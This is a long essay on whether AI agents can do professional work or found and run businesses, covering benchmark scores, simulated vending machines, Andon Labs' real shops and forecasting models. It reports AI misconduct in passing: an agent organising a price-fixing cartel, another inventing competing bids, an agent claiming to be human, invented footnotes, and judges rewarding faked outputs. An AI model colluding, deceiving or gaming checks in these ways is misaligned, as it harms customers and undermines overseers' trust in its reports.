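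These scores aren't limited to work outside software, since the 11 fields include software engineering, cybersecurity and chip design. Safety filters caused some failures by blocking requests in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would come first. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they benefit if current models do badly. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, criticizes the small number of tasks in each field.

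The zero in law is therefore weak evidence about legal work in general. The data company Snorkel AI has a separate legal benchmark that also requires agents to gather evidence, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on it 46% of the time.

*APEX-Agents* (2026), an earlier benchmark, gives a better idea of the size of the level gap because its tasks are short. Its 480 professional-services tasks take a person one to two hours and require several applications. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in January 2026, at 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5, which came third, has a software horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, so METR's curve would predict that it completes about 75% of 90-minute tasks. Its score was below 24%, which implies a horizon of less than 24 minutes, at most a thirteenth of its software horizon.

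Missing context may be only part of the reason. Tasks like these also require a complete answer that meets an expert's criteria, which are usually stricter than METR's automatic tests. It also matters a lot whether the one to two hours is the time needed by a newcomer or by someone who knows the files, as with the contractors and maintainers in METR's repository.

### A close look at three tasks

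Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) shows in more detail how agents fail. In February 2026, a staff member gave agents three tasks from the organisation's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted a task as complete only if he would use the result himself.

The first task was to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of AI automation. Claude Code had the research paper and the original site, so it had most of the context. It quickly built a working page, but the page lacked features, and many of its predictions were far from the original's.

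The second task was to write an article about a forecasting survey. Claude Opus 4.5 received the data and could read earlier articles to learn the house style. Its draft left out some of the survey's questions and explained the results with claims the data didn't support. The staff member gave about 40 comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems, but others appeared, and he decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.

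Part of the problem was that Claude lacked context a colleague would have, such as what an Epoch AI article needs to contain and how much evidence a claim requires. The staff member thought Claude's prose had held it back less than its weak data analysis and graphs and its not knowing his preferences. He expected developers to partly fix both problems, because models were improving quickly at code and would get better at retaining what they learned.

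The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the organisation's website and newsletter, which takes a person about two hours. One agent struggled to copy the text. Another copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. The task required little context, but clicking that button could have made the mistakes irreversible.

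He gave each agent a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and expected that chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. He found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn the writing, partly because good writing is hard to score. One person's informal trial can't establish a success rate, and newer models would surely do better. The trial is useful because the person judging the results was a real user who knew what the work was for.

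### Who checks the work

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could judge the freelance projects instead. The AI judge ranked the models correctly but passed far too much of their work. It passed about 21% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators passed 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, its pass rate was almost three times the human evaluators' rate.

Judging a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it from several sides, which agents do badly. An AI judge that looks only at GPT-5.5's attractive picture of the building would miss the flaws in the 3D model itself. Using such a judge in reinforcement learning would reward agents for faking pictures.

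Automatic tests can also be too lenient because they check only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared what tasks require with what their scores cover in three benchmarks, including GDPval, and found that the scores covered less than the required work in all three.

Of the benchmarks, they examined APEX-SWE most closely, going through the test code of 25 public tasks. In 13 of them, an agent could change the source data and still pass. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to online storage. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so a file of invented users would pass. Three altered scripts passed all six tests but failed once one check was added.

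The APEX-SWE audit shows that automatic tests can leave out essential requirements even in software, where checking is supposed to be easy. Wrong work could therefore pass these tests, but the audit doesn't show how often agents take advantage of this. One GDPval task instead leaves out part of the job. The agent reviews grants but doesn't have to get the review signed off or archived, as a grant manager would. Hua and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in the test, but it means that a high score is evidence only about reviewing grants, not about managing them.

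### Have these scores risen as fast as software scores?

The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but only by 14 percentage points. Neither number measures how fast agents are improving, because the score also depends on how hard the tasks are.

Suppose an agent's time horizon doubles twice on METR's curve, from one hour to four. Its success rate rises from 50% to 77% on one-hour tasks and from 2.7% to 8.3% on 64-hour tasks. The same improvement adds 27 points on the one-hour tasks and only about 6 on the 64-hour tasks, although it triples the success rate on the longer tasks and raises it by about half on the shorter ones.

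Comparing odds of success instead of percentages reduces this problem. GPT-5.5's odds on GDPval were about six times those of Claude Opus 4.1 seven months earlier. Over a similar period, the best odds on the Remote Labor Index rose about sevenfold. Progress on the two benchmarks may therefore have been fairly similar, even though their scores are very different.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 1.67% of the freelance projects, and Fable 5 completed 16.1% ten months later. If success falls with project length as it does on METR's tasks, the time horizon for freelance work doubled about four times, or every two and a half months. In the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 162.5, according to Epoch AI. At five points per doubling, METR's software time horizon would have doubled two and a half times, or every four months.

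Agents' performance on freelance work could therefore have been catching up with their performance on software, but this evidence is too weak to show it. If success falls twice as steeply with length, the doubling time for freelance work becomes five months, slightly longer than for software. GPT-5's score is also based on only four completed projects, and Fable 5 worked under better conditions. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that agents improved many times more slowly on freelance work than on software.

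A model's general capability was a poor predictor of its freelance results in the short run. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI of any model when Google released it in November 2025, but completed only three of the 240 projects, one fewer than GPT-5. At such low rates, one or two lucky projects can change the order. Fable 5's large lead over GPT-5.5 is less likely to be luck, yet its ECI is less than a point above that of GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5.

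Scores on Agents' Last Exam have also been higher since June. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best pass rate in November, 45.9%, on a revised version with 122 public tasks. This can't be compared with June's 26.2% because the tasks are different. On the same revised tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% and the newer GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, which would be almost one doubling at METR's slope. But a program can check every answer on this version, such as the fees due under a set of legal rules. The gains are therefore good evidence of progress on checkable work in other subjects, but much weaker evidence about work that a person has to judge.

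Percentages are no better for measuring the level gap. Snorkel AI's site lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on one software benchmark, 39.3% on a second and 16.6% on a third. The model's 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam falls within that range, so professional work can look easier or harder than software depending on which software benchmark is used. Human working times allow fairer comparisons, as with *APEX-Agents*, but only if the times are accurate.

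### Work that these benchmarks leave out

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes physical work, projects with direct client contact, such as customer service and tutoring, and projects whose results take a long time to assess, such as search engine optimization. These exclusions make it possible to repeat and score the projects, but they also remove much of what makes founding a startup hard. GDPx leaves out government, property and insurance because SemiAnalysis expects AI to earn its first large revenues in other sectors.

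Agents in these tests also don't have to work with human colleagues, whose plans and opinions might change during a project. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to come with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

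When AI takes over one part of a job, the remaining parts can also become more important. In an example from Epoch AI's staff member, if AI writes better questions than a podcast host can, the host's contribution will depend more on understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups. The Remote Labor Index tests the freelancer's side of a project, but a founder is usually the client, who has to decide whom a promotional video should persuade and whether it is worth $200 before anyone can make it.

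## Can AI agents found or run a business?

A direct test of an agent's judgement as a founder is to give it money and a business and see whether the money grows. Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI agents, has tried this in simulation and with real shops. In early 2025, agents in its simulation often gave up on running a vending machine within weeks. By September 2026, the best ones ran a machine at a profit for a whole simulated year, but the real shops have done much worse.

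### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether models can do a long job reliably when every step is easy. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent that does physical jobs such as filling the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and estimates how strongly each product's sales respond to its price. Sales also depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price.

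Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and GPT-4o averaged $335. One person, who had never seen the task before, reached $844.

That person stopped after five hours, when 67 simulated days had passed, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. Much of Sonnet's wealth was unsold stock, and only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with. So the result doesn't show that Sonnet was better at business than people, though Sonnet detected a weekend rise in sales that the person missed.

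At the person's pace, running the machine for a full simulated year would take about 27 hours, just below the 30 to 40 hours that Todd estimates for software horizons in late 2026.

Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had arrived. They often came later in the day, so it couldn't restock the machine. A person would have checked again that evening, but the agents got sidetracked. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini wrote its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none had any effect.

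Even rare failures of this kind are ruinous in a long job. If an agent has a probability *q* of derailing for good on any given day, its chance of getting through a year is

$$P = (1 - q)^{365}$$

An agent with a 1% risk of derailing each day has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. For a 90% chance, the daily risk can be no higher than about 1 in 3,500.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens (small pieces of text) of their history, plus any notes they had saved, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after filling that space. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Backlund and Petersson also report a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped, but this is weak evidence because, with nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere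 from about −0.56 to 0.75.

### A full year of trading

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee, but the agent has to run the machine for a simulated year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may quote outrageous prices or substitute other goods. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents also get better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The table shows averages over five runs. The Gemini 3 Pro result comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the others come from Andon Labs' leaderboard as of September 2026.

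| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The best models keep working steadily all year and buy at good prices, by haggling or finding better suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person would, but the $63,000 is an estimate of what the simulation allows, not a human player's result. The only person on record played the earlier version and did worse than Sonnet.

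How soon agents might reach $63,000 depends on how one extends the trend. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that pace, GPT-6 Astra's successors would need almost five years. But the best balance nearly tripled in the nine and a half months between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass $63,000 in about 13 months. These results can't show whether agents are improving more slowly at business than at software, because nobody knows how simulated profit translates into task length.

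Some of the profit also comes from conduct that could get a real company sued. Futurism reports that in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete at one location, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, but the model earned less than its predecessors. Avoiding deception may have reduced its earnings, although one model isn't enough to establish this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 partly returned to the older models' behaviour.

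Rivals also reduce profits. TechFeed reports that in an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol's balance was 23% below the $9,619 it averages when playing alone. Opus 5's was 37% below its solo result, so it finished behind Sol even though it does better than Sol alone. This was only one round, but it suggests that results without rivals may not predict which agent does best against them.

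Researchers have since simulated larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents run vending machines at several sites, lists simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. E-Commerce Bench has up to four online stores sharing one warehouse. A shopkeeper's early decisions affect stock and cash for months, so these simulations test how well agents handle the lasting effects of their decisions, which separate office tasks don't. However, all the simulated businesses are shops, and the designers chose the kind of business in advance, so the simulations test running a business much more than choosing which one to start.

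### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, their first test with real sales, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts.

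By August 2025, seven such machines were operating at AI and AI-adjacent companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and whom to buy from. The agents could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines or help with orders. Charging for this help makes the accounts more realistic because they then include the cost of labour.

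In December, Anthropic put an agent in charge of a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, with $1,000 and a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the agent running the kiosk bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists also persuaded it to give away its entire stock. Most shops don't have customers who are trying to make the agent fail, as the journalists were, but an online business should expect some, and they will tell others which methods work.

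Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a more ambitious test. Observer reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article in Spider's Web that draws on *New York Times* reporting. Luna found contractors to prepare the premises, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates, hired two people and wrote them a handbook.

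People also did a good deal of the work. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that Andon Labs obtained the permits and is the staff's legal employer. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay.

The shop had lost about $13,000, less than two months' rent, when Bloomberg reported on it. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that figure refers to sales, it is probably too low. Rent is almost $250 a day, and one employee working eight hours at $23 an hour costs $184, which leaves about $70 for the goods. If the goods cost half of what customers pay, the shop would need about $860 in sales a day to break even.

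KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. When SFGate visited in September, five months after the opening, it found no customers in the shop, which was still losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's summary.

A loss in the first months isn't strong evidence that AI can't run a shop, since many new shops run by people lose money too, and nobody opened a comparable one under a human manager. The $7,500 monthly rent is high for a business that sells candles and board games. It is also about 125 times the monthly cost of a simulated vending machine, so Luna had much less room for error.

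Andon Labs also had an agent run a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café was busy in its first two weeks. But Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running it before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. People may visit an AI-run café once out of curiosity, so its opening weeks are a poor guide to how many will come back.

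### Why the agents failed

The clearest problem in the San Francisco shop is memory loss. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten its own lateness policy and someone had to remind it. A human manager might also forget a rule in the handbook, but would be unlikely to forget 17 late arrivals. Spider's Web reports that mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

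Luna also made poor decisions about stock and prices. It kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale instead. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna by telephone, and it would quote $28 for a mug or $10 for a bar of soap. Spotting these faults doesn't take unusual knowledge of the market. Sales records would show that the candles weren't selling, and anyone in the shop could see customers give up on finding a price.

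Agents also still get facts about their situation wrong. *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (Resident, 2026) reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea. Such a mistake is less damaging than the delivery confusion in the first simulation, because the business can carry on.

Models have clearly become better at buying and negotiating. Every model on Vending-Bench 2 has the same tools, so the rise in scores from under $5,500 to over $15,500 must come from the models. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Later models make far more money from the same suppliers.

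It is harder to tell why agents stopped abandoning their machines. Newer models probably explain much of the change, but the second version of the simulation also added reminders, better notes and clearer scoring. An agent that mistakenly believes a delivery has arrived can recover more easily if it is reminded to check again.

Preventing customers from manipulating agents seems to require different procedures as well as better models. Adding a second agent as chief executive didn't protect the *Wall Street Journal* kiosk, perhaps because the two agents had similar weaknesses. A fixed rule against selling below cost would have prevented the giveaways without relying on an agent's judgement. But founders sometimes have good reason to sell at a loss, for example to win a well-known first customer, so the rule would also prevent some good decisions.

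Andon Labs is trying to make these comparisons easier with "digital clones", which ZenML describes as simulations that start from a copy of a real business. Researchers can try several agents from the same starting point, which they can't do with a real shop. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation, and a copy of a real business should be harder to recognise as one. But the simulation still has to predict how customers would have reacted to decisions the real business never made, and simulations have the least information about this part of the market.

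### What AI has done for human founders

AI could matter a great deal to new companies even if it doesn't run them. In *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) studied vibecoding, in which people ask a model for software and don't fully check the code. They collected data from Product Hunt, a website where new digital products find their first users, and used product descriptions from before generative AI to sort products into three groups. AI could do all the core development in the first group and only part of it in the second, where people still had to do the rest. The third group had little exposure to AI coding and served as the comparison.

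Cao and Bhatia couldn't see which founders used AI, so they compared how much each group grew after the tools spread. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{T_{\text{after}}/T_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{after}}/C_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

where *T* is the number of new ventures in an exposed group and *C* is the number in the comparison group. For example, if launches rose from 100 to 122 in the exposed group and from 100 to 110 in the other, the estimated effect would be about 11%.

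First-time launches rose even where AI could do all the development, but the additional products lost all their visitors within a year. Economically viable ventures increased only where AI could do part but not all of the work. This 11% increase came entirely from founders with a scientific or technical education or work experience.

Cao and Bhatia propose that the finding reflects how easily AI-built products can be replaced, rather than poor quality. If a model can build the whole product, rivals can copy it cheaply and customers can build their own. Anyone with the same model could build whatever an AI founder could build alone, so the founder would need some other advantage, such as better knowledge of its customers. The finding also fits the evidence from app stores, where the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't.

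The estimate assumes that the groups would have grown at the same pace without AI coding tools. A rush of investors into one kind of product at the same time could produce a similar result. Website visits are also an imperfect sign of viability, since a company that sells expensive software to 20 hospitals may have few visitors but plenty of revenue.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, looked at the whole US economy. They measured how often people used Claude for each of about 19,000 work tasks, then calculated an industry's exposure from the tasks its workers do:

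$$E_n = \sum_o s_{on} E_o$$

Here *E*ₒ is the exposure of occupation *o*, and *s*ₒₙ is that occupation's share of employment in industry *n*. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose 20% more in highly exposed industries than in less exposed ones. The main data were applications for employer tax numbers and a commercial database of US business sites.

The 20% compares startup formation in exposed industries with formation in the others, so the total number of startups may have grown by much less. For example, if formation rose from 100 to 110 in exposed industries and fell from 100 to 92 in the others, perhaps because founders changed industry, the estimate would be about 20%, but the total would have risen only from 200 to 202.

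The timing also suggests that AI wasn't doing the founders' work. The effect became statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes. That model could help draft a business plan or a piece of code, but it couldn't run a business. Some of the new firms sell AI products, so part of the increase came from founders drawn to a new market. Bena and colleagues find that the share of such firms is growing.

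New firms in exposed industries also start with about 25% fewer employees. Bena and colleagues report that total employment in new firms rose by 7%, although 20% more firms with 25% fewer employees each would imply a 10% fall. Their figures come from several databases that cover different firms, so they can't be combined exactly. The smaller teams could mean that AI is replacing early employees, or that it has become possible to start kinds of business that never needed many employees.

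### What would count as an AI founding a company

To count as having founded a company, an AI should choose the customers and the product, get the product made, win customers who come for the product itself, and cover its costs for long enough that luck or novelty can't explain the result. The costs should include computing and any human help. People could still sign legal documents and do physical work on the AI's instructions, as they do for human founders, but they shouldn't choose the business or correct the AI's important decisions.

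| Part of the work | Closest case | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the business | Luna chose the shop's style and stock | Chose a physical shop and provided the premises |
| Setting it up | Luna found and directed contractors | Signed the lease, obtained permits |
| Winning customers | Andon Market and the Stockholm café sold to the public | Ran public experiments that attracted press coverage |
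| Managing staff | Luna hired, scheduled and dismissed people | Employed them legally, handled pay and personnel matters |
| Covering costs | Agents made a profit in simulation | Supplied the money for the real shops and bore the losses |

None of these businesses meets the standard. Andon Market comes closest because Luna made so many of the decisions, but people chose to open a shop, and it has lost money. Some of the ventures on Product Hunt attracted an audience, but people founded them.

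A single profitable company wouldn't show how good AI is at founding companies, because some founders succeed by luck. Suppose 20% of human founders with a certain budget reach a hundred paying customers within a year. Testing whether agents do only half as well would take about 200 companies founded by agents and 200 founded by people, by the same rule of thumb as for a website test. With $100,000 for each company, as Luna had, the experiment would cost about $40 million and take a year, by which time several newer models would be available.

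## How can a software trend be turned into a forecast for other work?

Directly testing how well AI can found a company would be slow and expensive, so most forecasters start from the software trend and add an assumption about how other work relates to it. They may assume that AI performance on other work follows the software trend at a fixed delay, or that it improves more slowly. Some expect AI to improve in each domain only as developers pay for data and training in that domain. Others expect AI to automate AI research, which would then solve the remaining problems. These different assumptions can turn the same software data into forecasts that are years apart.

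### Why people still write their own emails

In 2025, the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, yet billions of people still wrote emails, most of which take far less time. Epoch AI tried to explain in a newsletter essay why AI hadn't taken over such short tasks.

Time horizons depend on the domain. If METR had measured chess instead of software, the same analysis would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and decades today, though Epoch AI notes that this relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time. Many jobs also need much more than 50% reliability. METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, but Epoch AI thinks this understates how reliable people are, because the way METR paid them encouraged them to guess quickly and give up early.

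Real tasks also depend on context. The essay lists what an AI would have needed to answer emails its author had received. For a message about a job, it would have to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. For a message about a project, it would have to know what people had said when they last talked. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording conversations raises privacy and security problems, and people would have to accept being recorded.

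Cutting work into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this problem. Every job is in principle a long series of one-second tasks, but Epoch AI considers it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do any one-second task could run the whole economy. Its reasons are that each piece depends on the others and that it is hard to tell which piece caused a bad result.

A one-hour software horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a founder's one-hour tasks. Epoch AI puts more weight on how quickly METR's horizons double than on their current length. To use the doubling time for other work, a forecaster also needs to estimate how far AI's performance on that work lags behind its performance on software.

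### A fixed delay

Suppose agents have a horizon of *H* in software, a horizon *g* times shorter in some other kind of work, and the shorter horizon doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it has grown to (*H*/*g*) × 2^(*t*/*D*). It reaches *H* when 2^(*t*/*D*) equals *g*, so the delay is

$$t = D \log_2 g$$

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon is 40 hours for software and 50 times shorter for finding customers, agents can handle only 48-minute tasks when finding customers. They would need log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach 40 hours. That would take about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 68 months if each takes 12.

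| Gap | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 50 times | 20 months | 40 months | 68 months |
| 500 times | 32 months | 63 months | 108 months |

At the fastest pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold error in the gap between software and other work changes the forecast by only a year. An error in the doubling time matters more, because a doubling time of 12 months instead of 3.6 more than triples the delay for any gap.

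If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles as fast in other work as in software, other work stays the same number of months behind. The best argument for assuming this is METR's comparison of nine benchmarks in other domains, which found "generally similar rates of improvement" (METR, *Featured Research*). An old forecast provides a small test. When the best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld was 42.5%, an Epoch AI essay predicted more than 85% by the end of 2025. Agents had reached only 72.6% by December but passed 85% the following summer, about half a year late. That is a fairly small error for a domain where agents had been doing poorly.

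However, a benchmark can make the gap look much smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% for robots handling objects in a simulation but only 12% for real household tasks. A forecaster who used the simulation score would conclude that robots had nearly caught up. A forecaster could make the same mistake about a founder's work if the only available scores came from simulated customers.

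### Slower improvement

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal company data is the most direct argument that AI improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, offers a possible reason in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and verification rather than to larger models. If he is right, the gains should be largest where such tools exist, and few exist for a founder's work.

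The forecast depends heavily on how long the difference in pace lasts. If software horizons double every 3.6 months and horizons for finding customers double every 12, agents will be able to do 40-hour sales tasks in 68 months. By then, software horizons will have doubled almost 19 times, to about 9,000 working years. Either the software trend will slow down long before then, or time horizons will stop being a useful measure of what agents can do. A forecaster who extends both trends unchanged will therefore exaggerate the eventual gap, even if the difference in pace is real today.

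The current pace of AI progress on software may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* plots time horizons doubling every seven months, doubling every 3.5 months, and returning from the faster pace to the slower one by the end of 2026. It suggests that the faster pace could be an artefact of METR's focus on coding, where developers concentrate their efforts. In that case, AI could be improving at its usual pace on other work while improving faster on software for a few years.

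The main objection is that the domains with repeated measurements don't clearly show slower progress. Progress in computer use has roughly kept up with software, and OpenAI's 50% horizon on internal tasks has grown much faster than the 80% horizon that Naam uses. But none of these measurements covers work like winning customers, so progress there could still be slower.

### Progress that developers pay for

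Forecasters who doubt that benchmarks are a good proxy for real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that AI is far from doing most jobs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI.

One reason to doubt benchmarks is that developers may have to teach models each kind of work separately. Patel's argument about browser and spreadsheet training is a version of this. A forecast then has to include the wait before developers start to invest:

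$$t = w + D \log_2 g$$

If developers start training on sales in two years, and the 50-fold gap then closes at 3.6 months per doubling, the total delay is 24 + 20 = 44 months. Agents' sales ability hardly improves before that training starts, so a forecaster who looks only at past sales scores might conclude that AI will never learn the job.

AI developers have the most reason to invest in improving AI at work that employs many well-paid people and is cheap to score. Founders are a small group, but much of their work overlaps with large occupations such as sales, marketing and accounting, so developers may well invest in those parts. The market for AI that helps decide which company to start is much smaller, and the data for training it is far worse.

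*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that implicitly assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland, whose timelines are short, thinks that modelling data separately would lengthen his forecast a little, at least where AI-generated data can't fully replace real data.

Transfer between domains is the strongest evidence that progress in a domain doesn't depend entirely on how much developers spend on training for it. If training on office work also improves software engineering, as it did in Surge AI's experiment, a neglected domain can make some progress before it has its own training data. Developers could also use AI to write training tasks more cheaply, though for sales this would require an AI that already understood customers fairly well.

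### Automating AI research

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead work for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They expect AI to speed up its own development, first by automating programming at AI companies. Faster research would then lead to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those of a company founder. If they are right, people don't have to solve memory, slow feedback or missing sales data in advance, because AIs that are much better at research would work on those problems.

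The first milestone in Lifland and colleagues' model is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland and colleagues now consider that method weak because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

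They now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes engineers at these companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* now and must reach *V*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{V-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling applies to the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, or 21 months, ending in spring 2028. But he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for current uplift, based on METR's second productivity trial. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months.

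By using uplift, the model also accounts for the gap between benchmarks and real work. If engineers lose time explaining tasks to agents or fixing the agents' code, uplift is lower, regardless of the agents' test scores. The model also allows for a long tail of coding tasks that stay difficult after AI can do most of the others. But none of this measures how far AI's progress on a founder's work lags behind its progress on software.

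Uplift is hard to measure, too. Anthropic's employee surveys put it at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Todd doubts the size of such estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because METR found that engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, that would imply an uplift of at least 1.7, but the choice was hypothetical.

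A third version of the model uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, including work other than software, but it also depends on prices and the supply of computing power. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. Still, he chose the inputs to all three himself, and all three concern programming ability.

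Other forecasters using similar methods get later dates. METR's *Notes* describes a simpler, eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowers this to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

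### METR's study of Anthropic

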